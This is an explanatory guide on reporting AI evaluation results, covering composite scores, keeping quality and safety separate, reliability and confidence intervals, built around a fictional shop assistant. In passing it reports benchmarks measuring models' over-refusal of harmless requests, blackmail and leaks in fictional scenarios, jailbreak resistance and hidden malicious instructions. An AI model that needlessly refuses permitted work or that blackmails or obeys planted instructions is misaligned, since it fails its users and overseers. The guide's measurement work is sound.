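# Reporting AI evaluation results: uncertainty and unmeasured risks

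## What does an AI evaluation report contain, and who relies on it?

An AI evaluation is a planned test of an AI model or system that yields evidence about what it can do or how it behaves. The model is the trained program, such as a large language model that writes text. The system is what a user interacts with, which includes the model and the instructions, filters and databases that a company has put around it. Evaluators present a set of items (questions, prompts or tasks), grade the outputs and summarise the grades in a few numbers. A benchmark is a set of items and a scoring method that a research community has adopted for comparing models. *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) traces benchmarking to tests of computer hardware, which helped buyers choose between competing machines. In the 1980s the US defence research agency DARPA paid for a similar test of speech-to-text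 systems, and researchers later applied the practice to language models.

Most people see evaluation results secondhand, in model reports, leaderboards or dashboards. A model report, which many developers call a system card or model card, is the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and risks. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language model Claude Opus 5 describes the model and then, area by area, the evaluations the company ran before release. A leaderboard is a table that ranks models by score. A dashboard is a page that shows an organisation's current results, often with coloured marks, for people who will not open the full report. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that the formats were incompatible and much of the context was missing.

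People disagree less than one might expect about what an AI evaluation report should contain. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, part of a series by an international network of government evaluation bodies, gives a short list of minimum contents: the purpose of the test and the use it is meant to inform, the method, the exact model or system and its settings, the limits of the result (including statistical uncertainty), and any conflict of interest. The post also says that evaluators must withhold some things, such as working methods for defeating a model's safeguards, or test questions that could end up in the training data of later models. The public version of a report may therefore have good reason to contain less than the one a government or the developer receives.

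Suppose that an online shop has built an assistant on top of a language model to answer its customers' questions. Before launch, the shop's evaluators put 100 customer questions to it, and it answered 83 correctly. They then tried 520 adversarial prompts, which are inputs that someone writes on purpose to provoke a harmful reply, and found no harmful reply. Nobody tested privacy leakage, that is, whether the assistant would reveal one customer's details to another. The shop's manager sees this results page:

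| Result | Mark |
|---|---|
| Quality: 83 of 100 answers correct | ✅ |
| Safety: 0 harmful replies to 520 adversarial prompts | ✅ |

The shop and its figures are fictional, but the route by which a test turns into a green tick is the usual one.

### From items to a decision

The choice of items determines what an evaluation's score can measure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* asks evaluators to define in advance the concept they want to measure, and to state what they have left out. A percentage alone conveys neither. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten language models. In four of the eight, more than 95% of the questions tested recall of facts; in a fifth, more than 95% called for analysis. A reader would take the result of any of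 these five for a cybersecurity score. The auditors also automatically checked 998 of the questions on which most models' answers differed from the key, and confirmed 238 errors in the key. Because these questions were already suspect, that error rate doesn't apply to benchmarks in general.

Next the evaluators run the system, which requires choosing many settings, including the wording of the prompt, the maximum length of an answer, the amount of reasoning, and whether safeguards are on. On one benchmark of security knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.3%. The test script allowed five tokens (fragments of words) per answer, but the service rejected any limit below 16, so every request failed. The 0.3% came from letters in the error messages that happened to match the right option. With the limit set to 16, the same model scored 81.4%.

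Even a correct set-up does not give the same output every time. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists sampling methods, hardware and the test environment among the causes, and criticises evaluators for often treating language models as deterministic. The shop also needs to know whether the evaluators tested the assistant with the instructions and filters it will use with customers. For a customer-facing application, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends testing with prompts, a style of interaction and a level of difficulty close to real use.

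A grader then decides whether each output counts as correct, or as harmful. The grader can be a person, a fixed rule in a program, or a second language model that works from written criteria. Berriche and colleagues found that the same outputs from a cybersecurity model called Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when the grading rule demanded an exact match with the answer key, and 80.0% when the rule accepted any reply that began with the right answer. A language model used as a grader makes errors of its own, and these can all skew the score in the same direction, for instance if it regularly mistakes one kind of reply for a refusal. The network proposes comparing the grader's decisions with human ones on a representative sample. The shop's zero depends on grading more than its 83 does, since a grader that failed to recognise harmful replies would also have produced a zero.

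A metric is the rule that turns all these grades into one number. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, describes testing as a source of evidence that systems meet goals while minimising negative impacts. Metrics fall into two corresponding groups: quality metrics, which measure how well the system does its intended job, and safety metrics, which measure how often or how badly it does something harmful, or how well its safeguards hold.

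Summarising makes results easier to understand, but it is also the step where the most information can be lost. On one task with 1,000 questions, Google's Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers, both correct. The benchmark excluded unreadable answers, so the reported score was 100%, but the score over all 1,000 questions was 0.2%. The choice of statistic also matters, since an average describes typical performance, while someone concerned about risk may need the worst cases. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) gives the example of an "11% hallucination rate", a measure of how often a model makes things up, and notes that such numbers rarely come with an explanation of 11% of what, for whom, or under which conditions. Reuel and colleagues try to fix this by attaching a full path to each score, showing what was measured and who reported it. For example, the path shows that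 GPT-5's 0.994 "on MATH" is its accuracy on a particular part of a smaller benchmark, MATH-500, as reported by one outside company.

It is unknown how common the more glaring failures are outside cybersecurity. Berriche and colleagues tested only that field, which they chose partly because mistakes are unusually easy to spot there. But every automated test involves answer limits, grading rules and denominators, so there is no obvious reason why the same failures wouldn't occur in other fields.

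Finally, a reader acts on the result, often using a threshold, which is the value at which a result changes from pass to fail or triggers an action. Someone at the shop set one threshold for quality and one for safety. A tick shows only which side of the threshold the number fell on. The manager cannot recover the items, settings, grader or metric from the tick alone, and nobody can recover them if the evaluators did not keep their logs.

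### What a confidence interval means

The shop's assistant would probably have got a different score from 83 on another set of 100 questions. Evaluators express this uncertainty with a confidence interval. In the Canadian post, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada uses the same score, 83% on 100 questions, and gives a 95% interval of 74% to 89%.

An interval needs a target quantity, the number that the evaluators are trying to estimate. NIST's *New Report* distinguishes accuracy on the exact questions in the benchmark from accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. Evaluators often conflate the two. The shop presumably cares about the second, because its customers will ask questions that aren't among the 100 in the test. Intervals for the larger population are wider because they also account for chance in which questions the evaluators picked.

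A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that would contain the true value in 95% of repetitions. A common mistake is to read an interval of 74% to 89% as a 95% probability that the true accuracy lies in that range. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to such errors, explains that any one interval either contains the true value or does not, and that the 95% holds over many intervals only if all the assumptions behind the calculation are correct. Statisticians can compute a range that does support the probability reading, but they must add assumptions about which values were likely before the test.

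Experienced researchers make this mistake too. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals read statistics. In one of them, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six statements about a confidence interval, all false. Only about 2% rejected all six, and experience made almost no difference. Another research group has criticised the questionnaire's design, though two later Chinese studies that used it also found that about nine in ten participants accepted at least one false statement.

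A second misreading is that 95% of repeat tests would score inside the first interval. In simulations, the share is closer to 83%, because the first score also contains random error. The Canadian post comes close to this error when it describes the interval as the range of scores to expect from a repeat with similar questions. Neither misreading need do the shop's manager much harm if the manager treats the range as a rough guide to how much the score might change with other questions. The greater danger is taking "95%" as an assurance about the whole test, because the interval doesn't account for poor questions or faulty graders.

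### Who reads the results

Developers read their own results first, often looking for something to fix. Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 people in research, product and policy work and found that scores were more often a reason to stop a model than to launch it. One research engineer called a very poor benchmark result a "hammer blow" to a project. A good result was seldom enough for a release, and one software developer had never seen anyone make a critical decision based on a benchmark. A strong result can also be a reason to hold a model back when the capability is dangerous. Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of a large increase in capabilities, and instead gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

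Buyers have to decide whether a system is good enough for their own work, which a ranking does not show. One engineer in the same interviews compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but poor for comparing the health of two people. Schwartz and Waters describe leaders who must reinterpret abstract scores for untested settings. These leaders ask questions such as "does this tool save my staff time or create rework?" and "does it shift liability to frontline workers?". The manager of the fictional shop faces the same problem, even though the evaluators work down the corridor.

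US federal agencies that buy language models must request certain documents from vendors, including cards with benchmark scores, according to *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary of a December 2025 US government memorandum. The Department of Energy (2026) notes in a letter on acquisitions that agencies must also enforce two principles when they buy these models, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. A high score in mathematics or coding would be weak evidence of ideological neutrality.

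Regulators and their advisers must judge whether a risk is acceptable, so they need to know how capable or harmful a model is in absolute terms. Knowing that it did better than last year's model is of limited help. They also have little time, and policy specialists told Reuel and colleagues that officials need clear takeaways because they cannot piece together the technical details themselves. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* also lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators as users of evaluation reports, most of whom will never have watched the test run. Members of the public usually rely on whatever figure a company chose to advertise when they decide whether to use a system and what to trust it with.

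The shop's manager must decide whether to switch the assistant on. The results page leaves these questions open:

- Should the manager weigh quality and safety together, or judge each on its own?
- How far might the share of correct answers move with other customer questions, and how serious were the 17 wrong answers?
- How often could the assistant still produce something harmful, given that no harmful reply turned up in 520 attempts?
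- Were the questions, the adversarial prompts and the grader good enough for the numbers to mean what their labels suggest?
- Would the assistant reveal one customer's details to another, and how could a manager notice that nobody had checked?
- Which value earned each tick, who chose it, and would a slightly worse result have lost it?
- What else would have to stand on the page for a busy manager to read it correctly?

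## Why should quality and safety be reported separately?

Suppose the shop can choose between two assistants, and its evaluators test both with more questions and harsher adversarial prompts than before. Assistant A answers 95% of the customer questions correctly and replies harmlessly to 70% of the adversarial prompts. Assistant B's figures are 80% and 85%. The manager is short of time and asks for a composite score, a single number that combines several metrics. The simplest composite is the mean.

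| | Quality | Safety | Equal weights | 70% quality, 30% safety | 30% quality, 70% safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 95 | 70 | 82.5 | 87.5 | 77.5 |
| Assistant B | 80 | 85 | 82.5 | 81.5 | 83.5 |

With equal weights, the assistants tie, but they would cause the shop different problems. B gets four times as many questions wrong as A, while A gives twice as many harmful replies as B. In a mean, a gain on one metric offsets a loss on another, which designers of such indices call compensation. Using equal weights means treating one point of correct answers as worth one point of harmless replies. No test can establish that they are worth the same, because that is a value judgement, and in the table the choice of weights determines which assistant scores higher.

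The choice of items also affects how much quality and safety each influence the composite score. If the evaluators used much easier adversarial prompts, both assistants might score about 99 on safety, and their composite ranking would depend almost entirely on quality, even with the same weights.

### Rare and severe harms

An average suits quality fairly well, because most wrong answers about delivery times do the shop little damage and the manager mainly wants to know how the assistant usually performs. It suits safety less well because it can obscure rare but serious harm. If one reply in 10,000 gives a customer's address to a stalker, 99.99% of replies are still harmless.

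If an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by using tools, behaved safely 99% of the time and caused a catastrophe the other 1%, its average would look excellent. For this reason, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety out of its overall score for agents. It calculates safety separately, as one minus the product of how often the agent breaks a rule and the average severity of the violations. Low-severity violations count as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1.

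Even this formula lets a lower frequency of violations offset their higher severity. An agent with a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks and an agent with a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks both score 0.99. Readers can tell the two agents apart only if the report gives frequency and severity separately, as Rabanser and colleagues do.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 166 relied mainly or entirely on the share of outputs that passed or failed. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those justified the levels from earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. They coded the benchmarks by hand and describe their counts as indicative.

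A single harm rate also combines harms that users encounter with very different frequency. In data that Yu and colleagues reanalysed, the model Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of prompts about self-harm and 95.1% of prompts for hateful or toxic content, so it failed about twice as often on hateful content (4.9% compared with 2.2%). Requests for hateful content were also almost three times as common in a collection of real conversations. Together, these differences imply about six times as many expected failures for hateful content. The estimate is rough, since it assumes that real requests succeed as often as benchmark prompts do, but a single refusal rate would not show the difference at all. A useful safety summary therefore gives a rate for each category of harm, along with the severity of the failures and the worst case that testers found.

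Some failures involve both quality and safety. When Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on τ-bench, a customer service simulation, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which is both a bad answer and a harm to the customer or the shop. A report can count such a case under either heading or both, as long as it states which.

### Harmful replies and needless refusals

Researchers generally measure safety as refusals of harmful questions, according to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), so the easiest way for a model to get a perfect safety score is to refuse everything. A model that does this also refuses harmless requests, a failure called over-refusal. For example, it might refuse to tell a shop's customer which glues give off poisonous fumes, even though the customer wants to avoid them.

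*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading a headline number can be. In the R-Judge benchmark, a model reads records of what AI agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The main metric, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches (recall) with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct (precision). A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and, because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a precision of 0.527. Its F1 is therefore 2 × 0.527 × 1 ÷ (0.527 + 1), or 0.69. Five of the 21 real models scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some degree. Balanced accuracy, which averages the results on safe and unsafe records, gives the program 0.5, the same as random guessing.

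Evaluators have to measure failures on both harmful and harmless tasks, because the evidence is mixed on whether one failure rate predicts the other. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models and found that those with better scores on refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on over-refusal. Wang and colleagues looked for a similar trade-off in agents, between avoiding harmful tasks and recognising harmless records as harmless. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order, −1 when the order is reversed, and near 0 when the orders are unrelated. With seven models the correlation was −0.64, which looked like a clear trade-off, but with 18 models it was 0.02.

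Evaluators also have to keep quality and safety apart. In the pilot of its programme for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), NIST (2025) counted a "guardrail violation" both when an application released prohibited content and when it withheld permitted content. Someone who knows only the number of violations can't tell whether to loosen the safeguards or tighten them. Newer work may create a similar difficulty. According to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs*, it counts helpfulness as part of a safe answer, for instance whether the model explains why it refused. It is sensible to want this from a model, but including it in the score makes a low score harder to interpret.

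The original results page lists 0 harmful replies to 520 prompts but gives no figure for over-refusal. The 83 correct answers show that the assistant doesn't refuse everything, but they are little evidence of how it handles harmless questions that sound dangerous, unless the evaluators included some.

### Safety scores that track general capability

Reporting quality and safety in separate columns helps only if the safety column measures something other than quality. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this is true for a wide range of benchmarks. The title is the paper's term for presenting gains in general capability as gains in safety.

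They began with 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, knowledge and reasoning, and put the scores of 26 chat models on a common scale. A technique called principal component analysis then found the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. This one combination captured about 71% of all the variation, and each model's position on it became its capability score. Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between the capability scores and each safety benchmark, after arranging every benchmark so that higher meant safer. A selection of the results:

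| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising stronger AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
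| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting human-written prompts meant to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user wants | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. By this standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA measured capability about as well as the tests designed for it. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks correlate strongly with capability.

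The choice of metric can matter as much as the property being measured. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, because the score also improves when a model gets more answers right. A measure that isolates calibration error had a correlation of 0.20.

Benchmarks at both ends of the table cause problems in a composite score. Averaging a quality score with TruthfulQA comes close to counting capability twice. If the quality score is averaged with the WMDP score instead, a model's growing skill and its growing potential for misuse largely cancel out.

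A safety benchmark can still be useful if its scores correlate highly with capability. Truthfulness matters even if it improves with capability, and two properties can rise together because developers work on both in each new model. Ren and colleagues conclude that if a problem shrinks as models grow more capable, safety researchers may do better to work on other problems. They also warn that a low correlation does not prove a benchmark is good.

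Later studies support the general warning but disagree on how capability relates to safety. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests models' tendency towards dangerous actions, found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a popular ranking of general ability. Wang and colleagues measured capability with two knowledge tests and found that it had a correlation of 0.60 with success in customer-service tasks, 0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat safeguards), and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. When they added newer models, the last figure shrank to −0.16, and they could not tell from the data whether the relationship had really changed. Safety scores on *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) ran from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A DeepSeek model that reasons before answering scored slightly lower there than one that does not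 (0.48 against 0.52), though this is only one pair of models.

Desai and colleagues, who had the widest set of benchmarks, found that those for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability than to one another. The relationship with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. One example is BBQ, a test of social bias. One item mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly, and accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias result reported in recent commercial releases.

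Safety benchmarks should also be reported separately from one another, even after those that track capability are removed. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused Ren and colleagues' data and found that many of the remaining benchmarks had very low correlations with one another, except for three jailbreak tests. Wang and colleagues found that, of 18 models, Llama-3.1-8B had the best score for not completing harmful tasks, but was second worst at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads and worst at recognising harmless records. Its good score may partly reflect low capability, because that benchmark counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. An overall safety score for this model would be close to meaningless.

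### Reliability as a separate result

Quality also includes consistency, which an average success rate doesn't show. Suppose two agents each succeed in 70% of attempts at ten tasks. The first always completes the same seven tasks and fails the other three, while the second has a 70% chance of completing any task on each attempt. The owner can give the first agent's three failed tasks to a person, but can't do anything comparable for the second agent because it might fail at any task.

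Rabanser and colleagues measure this with the formula (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the success rate on one task over repeated runs, and average the results over the tasks. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at each task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The first agent scores 1. The second has the same accuracy but scores (2 × 0.7 − 1)², or 0.16. They also measure robustness (whether a rephrased request or a technical fault disrupts the agent's performance) and predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results).

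They applied these measures to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid 2026. Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over that period. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The team used only two benchmarks, with one agent set-up for each, which is a narrow base for claims about agents in general. Their overall reliability score is a plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability, so here too a high score on one can offset a low score on another. They advise readers to look at the individual metrics that matter for their own use.

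Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which members of the same team sent to NIST in March, recommends reporting reliability separately from accuracy, showing how much results vary between runs, and including the worst outcomes as well as the average. It also recommends that evaluators say whether a person will check the system's work. An agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough to assist an employee but not to act alone. The shop's assistant answers customers directly, so the manager would want to know whether it gets the same 17 questions wrong each time.

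### The case for combining scores, and some compromises

The manager still has to choose an assistant, and choosing A over B trades safety for quality even if nobody writes down the weights. Publishing a composite at least lets others criticise that trade-off. The parts of a composite don't have to measure the same thing. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score for newborn babies, which adds up five distinct signs that need not rise and fall together. A single index is also quick to read and easy to follow over time. These are good reasons to publish a composite alongside its parts and weights, but they don't justify publishing it alone.

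One compromise is to set a minimum score for each category before comparing anything else. If the shop requires a safety score of at least 80, assistant A is ruled out, however many questions it answers correctly. Rabanser and colleagues treat safety this way, as a hard constraint. A high score in one category then can't make up for a score below the minimum in another, but somebody must still choose the minimums, and a pass or fail mark has its own problems.

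Evaluators can also report results as a profile, which lists quality and safety separately without combining them into a total. The drawback is that a profile often doesn't show which system is better overall. If system A is better on quality and system B is better on safety, readers have to decide which matters more. Arguably they should, since that is a value judgement.

NIST's measurement trees are designed to provide both a total and its parts. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes a structure with the raw data at the bottom, in which each higher point summarises the points beneath it by a stated rule. The top score depends on that rule. Take four results of 1, 3, 2 and 2, paired in that order. With means throughout, the pairs give 2 and 2, and the top score is 2; with maximums, they give 3 and 2, and the top score is 3. One tree ranks above another only if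 it is at least as good at every point, so A and B would again have no order. In GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, Mark Przybocki of NIST said that a single number is "often insufficient", and that readers of a tree can zoom in on specific behaviours or out to a high-level score.

The ARIA pilot had five organisations and seven applications, and NIST published example trees for three of the applications. Experts and human testers judged each application, and NIST converted their judgements to a risk scale from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. A meal planner scored 6.30 in tests with scripted prompts, 3.39 when people tried to break its guardrails, and 2.80 in realistic use. The top of the tree took the maximum of these three scores, so the meal planner's overall risk was 6.30. A mean would have given 4.16.

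The 6.30 at the top of the tree combines quality with safety. Lower down, the tree shows that it is the mean of five scores, the highest of which were 9.00 for basic functionality and 7.00 for response quality. Guardrail violations scored 5.33. A manager who saw only "risk: 6.30" might conclude that the planner was dangerous, when the larger problem was that it didn't work very well.

The trees also do not show how uncertain their scores are. The scripted test of the meal planner used only eight prompts, and Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge that its high scores come from small samples and carry through to the top of the tree. Taking a maximum adds to the problem, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be one that chance has raised. For these reasons, Greenberg and colleagues decline to rank models with the trees. NIST also left the weighting of the parts to later work, and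 its *ARIA Program Overview* rules out using ARIA for certification. The remedies that Greenberg and colleagues are considering include bootstrapping, which recalculates the scores many times from random resamples of the data to show how much each could vary.

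## How is the confidence interval of an evaluation score calculated?

The interval of 74% to 89% around the shop's score of 83% takes only a few lines of arithmetic to calculate. Evaluators first have to decide what quantity the 83% estimates, because the same answers give intervals of very different widths for different quantities.

### Choosing the target quantity

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST report AI 800-3, February 2026) defines benchmark accuracy as accuracy on the exact questions in the test, and generalized accuracy as accuracy on all similar questions.

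If the shop's assistant always gave the same reply to the same question, its benchmark accuracy would be 83%, with no sampling error. Real assistants' replies vary from run to run, so benchmark accuracy is uncertain too. The estimate of generalized accuracy also depends on which questions the evaluators picked.

Statisticians express both kinds of variation as variances (a variance is the average squared distance from the mean), and the two add up:

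variance of the score = (variance between questions + variance within questions ÷ runs per question) ÷ number of questions

An assistant's scores vary between questions because some are harder for it than others, and within a question because it answers the same question inconsistently. A confidence interval for generalized accuracy must include both sources of variance. An interval for benchmark accuracy is narrower because it includes only the variance within questions.

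*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) treats benchmark accuracy as the right target for reporting performance on a published benchmark, comparing two models on the same problems or auditing a fixed bank of items. Generalized accuracy is the right target when the problems stand in for a larger population of tasks, as the shop's questions do. The choice can change the result of a comparison. NIST notes in its summary of the report that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In that case, one model did better on the benchmark's questions but might not do better on a new set.

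The weak point of generalized accuracy is its reliance on "similar" questions. The calculation treats the questions as a random draw from some population, but evaluators seldom choose them that way. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises. They concede that treating these problems as a sample from a wider population is an idealisation. If the shop's evaluators made up their 100 questions themselves, the interval covers other questions that the same people might have made up. Any mismatch between those questions and the ones customers ask is a source of systematic error, which no interval in this family includes.

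### From a score to an interval

Count each correct answer as 1 and each wrong answer as 0, and call the assistant's true accuracy *p*. An answer is 1 with probability *p*, at a distance of 1 − *p* from the mean, and 0 with probability 1 − *p*, at a distance of *p*. The variance of one answer is therefore *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *n* independent answers makes the variance *n* times smaller. The square root of the result is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between a score and the true value:

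standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

For 83 correct answers out of 100, the standard error is √(0.83 × 0.17 ÷ 100) = 0.0376, or about 3.8 percentage points. Because *n* is under a square root, the shop would need four times as many questions to halve the standard error.

By the central limit theorem, the average score over many independent answers approximately follows a normal distribution, in which 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard errors of the mean. The simplest 95% interval is therefore 83% ± 1.96 × 3.76 points, or 75.6% to 90.4%. With one run per question, *p*(1 − *p*) includes the variance both between and within questions, so the interval is for generalized accuracy.

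In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends this calculation as the first step in analysing any large set of questions. Miller, who works at Anthropic, wrote the guide because developers tended to put the highest score in bold without testing whether the lead could be due to chance. Most later work on the subject, including the objections, starts from this guide. Miller suggests printing the number of questions beside each score and the standard error in parentheses below it. The shop's results page would then show "83% (3.8%), 100 questions".

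The Canadian post's 74% to 89% comes from a slightly different method, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. The normal interval uses the observed 83% to calculate the standard error, but the standard error really depends on the true accuracy, which nobody knows. Wilson's interval contains every possible true accuracy that lies within 1.96 of *its own* standard errors of the observed score. If the true accuracy were 74.45%, the standard error would be 4.36 points, and 1.96 of these reach up to 83%. If it were 89.11%, the standard error would be 3.12 points, and 1.96 of these reach down to 83%. Any value outside that range is too far from 83% to qualify. In general, with *p̂* for the observed score and *z* = 1.96, the limits are:

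(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The interval reaches further below 83% than above it, which makes sense because there is more room for error on that side.

### Small test sets

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object to the normal interval, which is based on the central limit theorem (CLT). They accept that it works for thousands of questions, but point out that specialised benchmarks often have only tens or hundreds. To compare methods of calculating intervals on small benchmarks, they simulated test results. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and generated 200 sets of results from each accuracy at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), which made 80,000 sets in all. Then they counted how often each method's interval contained the true accuracy.

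Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals and those from a Bayesian method contained it close to 95% of the time at every sample size tested.

A miss rate of 7.5% instead of the stated 5% is a defect, but it matters little for the shop, whose two intervals differ by little more than a point at each end. The normal method does much worse with small tests and extreme scores. For 19 correct answers out of 20, it gives an interval of 85% to 105%, which includes impossible values, while Wilson's method gives 76% to 99%. For 20 out of 20, or 0 out of 20, the normal interval has no width, so the shop's result of zero harmful replies would appear to have no uncertainty. Bowyer and colleagues found both faults in real results from a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions and a mathematics contest with 15.

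The Bayesian method starts with a prior, an assumption about which accuracies were likely before the test, and updates it with the results. Bowyer and colleagues use a prior in which every accuracy from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After 83 successes and 17 failures, the updated distribution is Beta(84, 18), and its middle 95% runs from 74.4% to 89.1%. This interval is almost identical to Wilson's, but a reader who accepts the prior can say there is a 95% probability that the true accuracy lies within it.

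A third option is the Clopper–Pearson or "exact" interval, which is calculated from the binomial distribution, the exact probabilities of each possible number of correct answers. It contains the true value at least 95% of the time whatever that value is, but this guarantee makes it wider. For the shop, it gives 74.2% to 89.8%. Bowyer and colleagues consider it too wide and recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval. Their advice is reasonable for a quality score, where an interval that misses the true value slightly too often does little harm, but a safety team may prefer the guarantee despite the extra width.

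The advice on bootstrapping has also changed. Miller calls it unnecessary for simple averages, but both later simulation studies found that it gives intervals that are too narrow on small tests. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated tests of fewer than 100 items, found bootstrap intervals too narrow in nearly every condition, and chose Wilson's method for a single score of right and wrong answers. Arawjo's software does not print any statistics for fewer than 15 items. These findings conflict with Miller's advice less than they seem to, because Miller assumes a large number of questions. Wilson's interval can be used for right-or-wrong scores at either size, since it is just as easy to calculate and no worse on a large test.

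### Related questions

All these formulas assume that the answers are independent. Suppose the shop's evaluators wrote the 520 adversarial prompts by thinking of 52 tricks and wording each in ten ways. An assistant that resists one wording of a trick will probably resist the others, so another wording adds less information than a new trick would.

Statisticians call each group of related items a cluster. They measure how similar the results within a cluster are with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 if items in the same cluster are no more alike than any others and 1 if they always give the same result. In a cluster of *m* items, each item is correlated with *m* − 1 others, and these correlations multiply the variance of the average by

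design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With ten wordings per trick and a modest ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The 520 prompts give about as much information as 520 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 274 independent ones, and a standard error calculated without accounting for the clusters is too small by a factor of √1.9, or about 1.4.

Miller's version estimates the correction from the results. For every pair of questions in the same cluster, it multiplies the two scores' differences from the overall average and adds the products to the variance. If related questions tend to come out right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, the standard error for an Anthropic model roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34, so the benchmark measured this model about as precisely as 1,000 unrelated questions would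 have. The standard error grew by a factor of 1.9 on MGSM, which contains the same mathematics questions in several languages, and by a factor of only 1.1 on RACE-H, another reading test.

The size of ρ therefore matters, and it varies widely. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) reports it for two benchmarks. It was 0.74 on GSM-Symbolic, which creates variants of school mathematics problems by changing their details. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix faults in 12 software projects, the correlation between tasks from the same project was only 0.037. With these values, the shop's 520 prompts would be equivalent to 68 and 390 independent prompts, respectively.

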